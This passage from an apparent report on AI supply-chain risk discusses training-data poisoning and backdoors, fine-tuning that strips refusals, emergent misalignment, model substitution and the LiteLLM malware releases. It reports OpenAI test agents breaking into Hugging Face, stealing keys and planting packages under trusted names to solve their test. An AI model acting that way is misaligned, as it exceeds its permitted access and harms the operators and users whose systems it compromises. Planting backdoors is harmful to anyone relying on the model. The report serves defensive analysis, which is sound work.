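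Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a project by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Repeating every combination three times produced 72 models.

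With k poisoned documents of t tokens each and a model of P parameters trained on the usual amount of text, the poisoned share of the data is

f = k × t / (20 × P).

The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so if success depended on the share, the attack should have been far weaker in the largest model. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and observed rises of more than 200.

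They found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so an ordinary evaluation would probably have missed the backdoor.

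Size therefore offers less protection than people had assumed. The result also weakens the case for buying a model and its filter from unrelated developers, because both may have trained on the same public web pages. A few hundred documents in both datasets could, in principle, create the same backdoor in both models.

Nobody demonstrated such an attack on a real supply chain. The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas an attacker would have to get them past a developer's data selection. Souly and colleagues consider that feasible and cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Earlier studies disagree about this, and in a further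 experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and training a filter to approve one kind of dangerous message might require more poisoned documents. Commercial models are also much larger than the largest model tested, which had 13 billion parameters.

### The hub as a component

Most people who use an open-weight model get it from Hugging Face rather than from its developer. Fortune (2026), citing figures from Nvidia, reports that the site hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets and has over 18 million users. A product that depends on an open-weight model or filter therefore usually depends on the site too, at least for the download. Some applications download the weights again whenever a new server starts, so they cannot add capacity while the site is down. Keeping a local copy of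 the weights avoids this problem.

Software usually requests a model by account name and model name, and neither guarantees what the file contains. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks reported that strangers could register the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts. An application that still requested a model under the old name could then receive the stranger's model. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a cruder impersonation, in which a page posing as OpenAI's spread password-stealing software in May 2026. It reports 244,000 affected users, a figure that nobody seems to have confirmed. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, but the harmful program was stored elsewhere, so the scan could not find it.

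A user can guard against substituted files by recording a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash. If the clinic's vendor records the hash of the filter it tested and refuses any file that doesn't match, nobody can swap the weights unnoticed. The vendor must store the hash somewhere other than the hub, because an intruder who can replace a file there may also be able to replace a hash published beside it.

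Model signing adds proof of origin. The developer uses a secret key to sign the hashes of a model's files, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a common tool for this in April 2025. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved exactly these files, but not that they are safe. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the poisoned model, and anyone who steals the key can sign any files they like. Fine-tuning and compression also produce new files, which the original signature does not cover, so whoever makes them has to sign them and name the signed base model they came from.

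OpenAI's runaway agents made this kind of substitution during the same tests. OpenAI kept an internal store of software packages so that machines under test did not have to fetch them from the internet. The agents put their own content into this store under the name of a trusted package. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. A machine that relied on the name would have accepted the replacement, which a check against the correct hash would have caught.

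Converting model files to a safer format can also create a shared point of failure. Some older formats can carry code that runs when a user opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the model's numbers and a description of them, and Hugging Face offers a service that converts old files to it. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could have hijacked this service and used its identity to propose altered files to many other projects on the site.

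### The breach of July 2026

The agents from OpenAI's tests got into Hugging Face through a service that processes datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a malicious dataset had run code on one of the company's machines and that the intruder then collected passwords and keys. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. On 21 July, OpenAI said they were its own.

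OpenAI published a fuller account in August. The agents ran their own commands on 41 machines that process datasets, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They sought material that would help them solve their test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the customer content they accessed amounted to five datasets, all apparently connected with such tests.

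The hosted models seem not to have been altered. Hugging Face checked its own published software and declared it clean, but said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets and applications. The agents came closest to the site's own software on 13 July, when they used a stolen key to alter a private code repository and proposed a change, which never reached a release. If they had changed the code that delivers files, users with a hash or signature from another source could have noticed an altered model, but most others would have had to trust Hugging Face.

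METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their analysis focuses on a message board that the agents improvised to cooperate. OpenAI's report describes security alerts on 27 June and 5 July, both before the period they were asked to review. After the June alert, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

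The investigation also showed a benefit of weights that nobody can withdraw after release. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and first tried to analyse it with commercial models through their APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because a log of an attack looks much like an attack. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Without such a model, other companies' safety measures would have delayed its response to the break-in. Attackers can run the same model just as freely, and Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

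### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue. HotHardware's *It's Official* reports that Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and neutral between suppliers and to let users choose their hardware and cloud company. MLex's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for nearly $13bln* (2026) quotes a further promise to improve the platform's reliability and safety. A richer owner could be useful after July's breach.

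Nvidia has not completed its purchase of Hugging Face, which it expects to close in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. The inquiry may not lead to any action.

If the sale goes through, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, could supply both the chips that run the clinic's filter and the website it comes from. Copies that users have already downloaded would keep working whatever Nvidia decided, but new releases and corrections, including those for safety filters, would mostly reach users through Nvidia's site.

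## Fine-tuning pipelines and data suppliers

Companies cannot download a closed model's weights, so they fine-tune the model through a service run by its developer or a cloud company. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes the usual division of work. The customer cleans and uploads its data. The provider trains the model, keeps the weights, hosts the result, and charges for both training and later use. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which sell AI assistants to lawyers, both fine-tune OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, Oracle Health runs a clinical agent on fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini models.

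### From upload to deployment

Suppose the clinic's software firm uses such a service. It first collects patients' questions with good answers. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the minimum is ten examples and 50 is a sensible start. Only the firm checks the data at this stage. If it skips the check, an old email in which a nurse gave the wrong dose can enter the training data as a good answer. Later checks will probably miss it, because a polite email with one wrong number does not look harmful.

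The provider then screens the upload. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* explains that Azure stops a job if an automatic check finds violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity. Without the screen, an openly harmful dataset would go into training, and only the test afterwards could stop the resulting model. The screen can also obstruct safety work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, complained that it rejected violent examples that her organisation's classifier needed, although the organisation already had permission to change its content filters. A vendor training a guard model to recognise violent messages could have the same problem.

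During training, the provider can protect the model's refusals by adding refusal examples to the customer's data or by limiting how much training can change the model. If it does neither, the model may lose its refusals, and the provider has to rely on the test after training to detect the loss.

OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the model and applies thresholds that customers cannot change. If the provider skipped this test, a model with weakened refusals would go live unless the firm noticed. As OpenAI tells its customers, the firm also needs its own test, because the provider's does not cover everything that could go wrong in a clinic.

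The provider's safety test can change. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals, previously passed on exactly same dataset*, a customer reports that a model failed although the same data and settings had earlier produced one that passed. A reply says that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. Nobody has verified the account, but customers have much more reason to report good models that fail than bad models that pass. Microsoft records only whether a model may be deployed, so a firm cannot later check how narrowly its model passed.

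After deployment, the remaining checks are the provider's API filters and the clinic's own filter and monitor. In the clinic's fault tree, a patient came to harm unnoticed only if a host outage coincided with a bad answer. If fine-tuning has removed the assistant's refusal to discuss overdoses, a bad answer is almost certain whenever a patient asks about them. An outage alone is then nearly enough to cause unnoticed harm, provided the application fails open.

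### Repairs depend on the service

A firm that finds its fine-tuned model no longer refuses harmful requests can try to restore the refusals with more training, but only while the provider offers it. OpenAI's *Finetuning jobs are intermittently failing* (2025) records a fault in December 2025 that lasted about 29 hours from the first notice to full recovery. OpenAI is also phasing out the service. It closed fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and to inactive ones on 2 July. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, no customer will be able to start a training job from 6 January 2027, although existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

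For a time, a firm may therefore be running a model it can no longer retrain. It could still change the model's instructions, add a filter or start again from another base model, which would need new tests. OpenAI plans to shut down its own testing platform before then, on 30 November 2026. Customers of GPT-4o had one alternative, Microsoft, which announced that it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of that model from April 2026.

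### Why refusals are easy to lose

The best-known evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from the two companies' lists of forbidden uses. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

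| Harmless training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not tested | 0%, 18.8% |

Deliberate attacks did more damage. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But the table is more relevant to the clinic, because its software firm means no harm and the firm's data would pass any screening. Refusals weakened more on some topics, such as malware and fraud, so a short test on topics where refusals held up better could miss the damage.

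Both models are old, so the figures do not predict how a current model would behave. But the mechanism is probably not specific to these models. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows, and the knowledge remains. Stanford HAI, a research institute, points out that the models trained on ten harmful examples also complied with kinds of request that the examples had not covered. This suggests that fine-tuning had removed a restraint and exposed existing behaviour.

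Later work found that narrow training can have even broader effects. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time on a selection of unrelated questions, while the original model never did. Unlike Alpaca, this dataset was harmful, but a screen for violent or hateful text isn't designed to reject insecure code.

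One defence is to mix refusal examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 and 1,000 of them to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. All three rates were still well above the original model's 5.5%, and adding 1,000 examples worked no better than adding 250.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), by some of the same researchers, reported better results from limiting how far fine-tuning could alter the first few words of an answer. It found that safety training mostly affects those words, which is why a small change there can undo it. With this limit, Llama-2 complied with about 3% of harmful requests after training on summaries of conversations, compared with 23% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its summaries were nearly as good. A provider can impose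 the limit on everyone who uses its service, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

A different approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The method would not suit the clinic, because an assistant needs to know about overdoses to warn patients about them.

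### Design choices that carry over

A base model's developer also makes choices that its customers may want to reverse. Hopkins and colleagues studied what a reversal costs, using fairness as their example. Suppose the developer trains a base model so that its output hardly depends on one attribute, such as a person's sex. A customer fine-tunes the model and wants its output not to depend on a second attribute. Their theorem gives

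(εᵥ / εₚ) · C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ ηᵥ · C₆.

Here εₚ measures how strongly the base model's output still depends on the first attribute, and εᵥ measures the same for the fine-tuned model. The weights the customer learns have size ‖r‖, and ηᵥ is the remaining dependence on the second attribute. C₅ and C₆ depend on the particular models.

If the customer lets the output depend on the first attribute five times as strongly as the developer did, the left side becomes five times as large. The customer then needs larger weights, which require a larger ηᵥ. So the customer can undo the developer's choice, but may have to give up some of its own goal or some accuracy.

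Hopkins and colleagues tested this with more than 10,000 image classifiers trained to tell water birds from land birds. Water birds usually appear against water in the pictures, so a classifier can rely on the background instead of the bird. The researchers penalised this to varying degrees, both when training the base models and when fine-tuning them. The stronger the penalty in the base model, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the models fine-tuned from it. The base model's penalty affected the results more than the one applied in fine-tuning.

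The theorem assumes that the customer adjusts only how the model combines features it has already learned, but fine-tuning a language model often changes more than that. Nobody has shown the same trade-off for refusals. Still, the result is a good reason to test several properties together. If the clinic's firm relaxes a base model's refusal to discuss any dose, it should also check whether the assistant has become worse at something else, because testing only the refusal would not reveal that.

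### Traits that pass through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but three-digit numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. This data never named the animal, yet the student often named it as its favourite. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate at which the student chose wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's default instructions, and to 97.9% when the instructions in both training and testing told the model that it was ChatGPT.

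Cloud and colleagues saw subliminal learning when teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally not when their bases differed. Nief and colleagues found narrower conditions using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the original weights, which stay fixed. The effect was strongest when the addition was of intermediate size, though the best size varied from animal to animal, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, differed between training and testing. They found no effect in Llama 3.1 and call subliminal learning an unstable channel.

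The effect may be more stable in commercial use. Cloud and colleagues reliably found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models. A product also tends to keep the same system prompt from training to daily use, and the trait appears when the prompt stays the same. A safety test with a different prompt could miss it.

Training one model on another's answers is common, and OpenAI recommends it in its guide as a way to make a small model perform like a large one. If the clinic's vendor trained its filter on the assistant's answers, and both were built on the same base model, the filter might pick up a fault from the assistant that no one could find by reading the data. This is speculative for now because Nief and colleagues studied only harmless preferences, although Cloud and colleagues reported that harmful tendencies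 could pass in the same way.

### Labelling firms with competing customers

People also supply training data. Developers hire firms such as Scale AI to find workers who write example answers, rate a model's replies and mark which requests it should refuse. Several competing developers may use the same firm. A clinic that buys its assistant and its filter from different developers to avoid a shared defect could still get two models trained on data from the same workers.

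In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI kept working documents for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. An outsider who altered the instructions for labellers could have changed what a model learned without touching the developer's systems, perhaps by the kind of poisoning described in "Model weights and the places that distribute them". There is no evidence that anyone did this. Scale AI said it was investigating and turned off public sharing.

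That month Meta also bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI said it was winding down its work with Scale. The change of owner had made one supplier unattractive to several developers at once. Moving to a rival does not remove the risk of relying on a shared supplier. Mercor, another labelling firm, said in 2026 that it had been affected by the compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway.

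There is no public case of one labelling error making two developers' models less likely to refuse the same requests. Developers write their own labelling instructions and check samples of the work, which makes such an error less likely. It would also be hard to trace, since few developers say who labelled their data.

### Responsibility after a modification

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties of a general-purpose model's provider include documenting the model and, for the most capable models, assessing serious risks. As an indicative test, European Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies such a model as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the new provider's duties generally cover only the modification.

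A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. By this estimate, a base model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³. If the clinic's firm fine-tunes the model on 50,000 examples of 200 tokens each, it uses 10 million tokens and about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The firm would need 500,000 times as many operations to reach the one-third threshold.

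The Alpaca dataset has about 50,000 examples, and training on it raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%. A rule based on computing power can miss changes like this, because refusals can disappear after very little training. It can also flag a company that trained a model on another 5 trillion tokens and then taught it to refuse again, even though this might make the model safer.

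A company can apply the Commission's test before it starts modifying a model, and the test spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for large developers. Comparing a model's refusals before and after the modification would directly measure how many were lost, but regulators would have to agree on the questions, and companies could train their models to pass. OpenAI and Microsoft already test the models that customers fine-tune on their services. No one is required to run such tests when a firm downloads the weights and trains them on its own machines. The firm may have other duties under the Act as the provider of the finished product, but below the one-third threshold it does not take on a model provider's duties, however many refusals the model has lost.

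## APIs, gateways and the software between them

A model that reliably refuses questions about overdoses does not help a patient whose question reaches a different model. Several programs, often run by different companies, sit between the clinic's screen and the model's weights. Any of them can alter a question, send it to another model or skip a safety check.

### One question, there and back

Suppose a patient asks again how far they can safely exceed the prescribed dose of a painkiller. The application sends the question to the input filter. If the question passes, the application adds its system prompt, which includes an instruction not to name doses, and sends both to a gateway. The gateway rewrites the request in the format the provider requires and attaches the clinic's key, a secret string that identifies the customer to charge. The provider's API checks the key and may run its own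 filters. A router then picks a model and a machine, and an inference engine, the program that runs the weights, produces the answer. The answer returns by the same route, and the application shows it to the patient and copies it to the monitor.

Encryption protects the question while it travels between companies, but each company decrypts it to do its part, so the company at every stage in this table can read what the patient wrote.

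| Stage | How it can change the content | Where it can send the content | How a check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Adds instructions, drops old messages | To another gateway or model | It calls the model without calling the filter |
| Gateway | Translates, moves or shortens parts | To another provider | The other provider lacks the first one's filters |
| Provider's API | Blocks or rewrites text | To another region | A customer's setting weakens the filter |
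| Router | Usually leaves it alone | To another model or version | Nobody tested the model it picks |
| Inference engine | Runs compressed weights or different settings | Back to the API | The test covered other weights or settings |
| Return path | Cuts an answer short | Into logs | The patient reads the answer before the monitor does |

Many customers use a gateway to keep an application running when a provider fails. If the usual provider stops responding, the gateway can send requests to another within seconds. But Azure's filters run only on requests that reach Azure, so a request diverted from Azure to another company gets that company's filters or none.

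A gateway can also alter requests by mistake. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, lets a program call more than 100 models through one interface. According to LiteLLM, for six days in July 2026, two of its versions moved system messages from their place in the conversation to a separate field. This affected requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to Amazon's Bedrock service. The requests succeeded and the answers were correct, but some customers' daily spending doubled or tripled because Bedrock could no longer reuse work stored from earlier requests. If a similar mistake had dropped the clinic's instruction about doses, the clinic probably could not have detected it from its bill.

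In September, one customer's gateways crashed when the model provider kept failing while a supporting database was unreachable. The gateways kept retrying, and a bug made them log the growing record of retries with every request. One process used 61 gigabytes of memory. If a filter runs inside the gateway, a crash like this stops both the filter and the answers. An application that then calls the provider directly gets its answers back without the filter.

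### The same name, a different model

A customer requests a model by name, and the provider decides which model the name refers to. Some names always point to the newest version, while others include a date and should stay fixed. If the clinic tests its assistant under the first kind of name and the provider later releases an update, the test report no longer describes the model patients are using.

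*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. Customers therefore could not assume that an update would make a model more cautious.

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, cite another result from that study, in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between two versions. The researchers could compare the versions because OpenAI offered both under dated names, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the problem when they add that customers had no way to select the earlier one. Their complaint is fairer once a provider withdraws the old version, because a customer can then restore its own prompts and filters but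 not the model it designed them for.

A router adds another source of variation. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, describe GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, partly by how complex the conversation seems. API customers usually choose a model themselves, but some gateways, including LiteLLM, offer routing too. If a router sends a share r of questions to model A and the rest to model B, the overall failure rate is

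p = r × p_A + (1 − r) × p_B.

If a router sends 90% of traffic to model A, which fails on 1% of dangerous questions, and the rest to model B, which fails on 10%, the overall failure rate is 1.9%. A tester whose questions all look difficult might reach only A and report 1%. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can reword the question until the router sends it to B.

Even when a model's name includes a date, the systems that run it can change. In August 2025, Anthropic accidentally sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and Anthropic said its evaluations had not captured the decline in quality that users were reporting.

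A host can also save memory by running a compressed copy of an open-weight model under the original name. Mild compression may do little harm (see "Model weights and the places that distribute them"), but the customer may not know how heavily the host has compressed the model.

### Detecting a substitution

Asking a model for its name proves little, because models often get it wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the weights, collects several answers to each, and calculates how far the two sets differ:

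MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)].

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the API, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average. If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the result is close to zero.

The researchers tried the test on models they had altered in known ways, for example by compression or fine-tuning. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a host offers a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's own weights. At the usual false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would explain only one or two.

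Those results are out of date because hosts and models have changed. They also do not show that 11 hosts cheated, because a software bug or different prompt formatting can produce the same result as a compressed copy of the model.

A host can make substitution harder to detect by sending only a share q of requests to another model. MMD² is then multiplied by q², so the tester needs roughly 1/q² times as many answers, or about 100 times as many when q is 10%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) tried evasions of this kind and found that tests based only on text were unreliable against them and against mild compression.

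More sensitive tests use log probabilities, which show how likely the model considers each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a test that requests a single token many times and averages these numbers. It could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many APIs do not return log probabilities. Customers of a closed model also have no trusted copy to compare it with, so they can detect that the model has changed since last month but not whether last month's model was the advertised one.

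Substitution seems to be worst among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three services that claimed to offer well-known closed models, and about 46% of its identity tests failed. A clinic that buys directly from a developer or a large cloud company faces a much smaller risk.

The clinic could also test the behaviour it cares about. Suppose it sends 200 questions a day that the assistant should refuse, and the assistant normally answers four of them, a failure rate of 2%. The daily count has a standard deviation of about two (√(200 × 0.02 × 0.98)). If a silent change raises the failure rate to 6%, the clinic will see about 12 failures a day and should notice. With only 20 questions a day, the expected number of failures would rise from 0.4 to 1.2, which is easy to miss.

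### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM

A gateway connected to ten providers usually holds keys to all ten. A thief with a clinic's key can call a provider directly, bypassing the clinic's filter and monitor. The provider may then see abuse in the clinic's name and suspend the account. In 2026, attackers twice put malware that steals such keys into official releases of LiteLLM.

| | March | October |
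|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Way in | A compromised security scanner | A leaked key that nobody had revoked |
| Time on PyPI | 40 minutes or about three hours, depending on the source | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 40,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Infected |

PyPI is the main public store of Python packages, and a Docker image bundles a program with everything it needs to run.

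The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner used by LiteLLM's build system, which turns source code into releases. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that a script always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking it against a known hash. Attackers published a malicious version, and LiteLLM's system ran it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes that credentials stolen this way gave the attackers access to its publishing system. On 24 March they uploaded two infected versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

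LiteLLM says the infected packages were available on PyPI for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, which is probably too short. FutureSearch (2026), whose employee Callum McMahon discovered the malware, puts the upload of the second version at 10:52 and his discovery at 11:40. A transcript quoted by Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, shows that PyPI was still serving the infected version when McMahon confirmed the finding. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. LiteLLM itself warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00.

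A plugin in McMahon's coding tool, Cursor, depended on LiteLLM and downloaded the infected version without his asking, six minutes after its upload. The malware ran whenever Python started, and it started Python itself, so it multiplied until his laptop froze with some 11,000 processes. He first suspected a runaway session of Claude Code. Without that flaw in the malware, the discovery might have taken much longer. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes an earlier attack on Ultralytics, a package for image-recognition models, that developers spotted after it began mining cryptocurrency on their machines. Malware that only made a filter approve a certain phrase would use hardly any computing power, so developers would not notice it this way.

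InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads of an infected version of LiteLLM, although one company can account for many of them. People who had pinned an older version were safe, as were users of the official Docker image. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A domain's appearance in the archive does not prove that attackers entered that company's systems.

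Mercor, the data-labelling firm, said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack on LiteLLM. LiteLLM does not mention Mercor in its account, so the link rests on Mercor's statement, which it had little reason to invent. There is no public evidence that the attackers changed training data or instructions for labellers.

After March, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish releases, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports. The October attack got past both measures. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. Staff noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises what followed. On 10 October the attacker used the key to obtain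 an owner's access token for LiteLLM's GitHub account, and used that token to steal two engineers' tokens. Early in the week of 21 October, LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could together publish a release. On the 21st the attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Defeating the two-person rule appeared to require two separate failures, but one leaked key led to both tokens. This is a common-cause failure, which the clinic's three models could also suffer. Signing did not help either, because LiteLLM's own system ["built, signed and published"](LiteLLM) the malicious version.

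Several security firms spotted the malware within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but PyPI offered it from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Docker images stayed infected until 14:20, including those labelled "latest" and "main-stable", which an automatic update might fetch. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the malware used Python's startup files to run even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The malware also searched the gateway's database for providers' keys. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to.

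No one has reported that either attack altered a filter or a model's answers. But the October malware could download and run further code, which on a gateway could skip a filter, redirect questions or rewrite answers.

### What 11,508 packages mean

LiteLLM is one package among thousands. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects to estimate how much software an AI system relies on. They listed the jobs the system needs done, such as storing data, training models and filtering outputs, and used a language model to suggest projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, showed that someone used it in production, and made sure every job had at least one.

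Cesarano and Monperrus found that the 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Those packages depend on others, which brings the total to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

The clinic's assistant would not use all 48 projects, so the total probably overstates how much software it uses. But the count covers only what package managers can trace, which excludes graphics drivers that load when a program runs. It also omits the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++. It includes no commercial APIs because the stack is entirely open source.

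The package total also doesn't show how many single points of failure there are. A package may draw charts for a report and play no part in answering patients, or a substitute may take over when it fails. A product can also use a company's service without installing the company's package. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package, but LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's API directly. The causes of LiteLLM's own two compromises would be easy to miss in such a count, because a script installed the scanner from outside the package managers that the researchers traced, and the leaked master key was not a package.

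Which packages are single points of failure again depends on the top event. For "dangerous answer, no alert", an ordinary fault in most packages would have no effect, and only a few packages could cause the failure alone. For "someone steals the clinic's keys", almost any package installed alongside the gateway could cause the failure alone, because malicious code in it can usually read whatever the gateway can read. The clinic can reduce the second risk by running the gateway on a separate machine with as few packages as possible and giving each key only the permissions it needs.

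## Shared filters and shared testers

A gateway can skip a filter, and the filter itself can depend on outside suppliers. The clinic's vendor may use a classifier that someone else trained. It may send each message to a moderation API (a service that classifies text or images for other companies' products) or run an open guard model that anyone can download. Thousands of other products may rely on the same classifier. Outside testing is also concentrated, because a few organisations test the most capable models for several competing developers.

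### From a message to a decision

A moderation API typically returns a score for each of several categories, such as violence or self-harm. The score is usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning the classifier is more confident that the message belongs in the category. The application compares the score with a threshold, then blocks the message, diverts it or lets it through. Llama Guard, a family of open guard models from Meta, instead writes "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with a code for the category.

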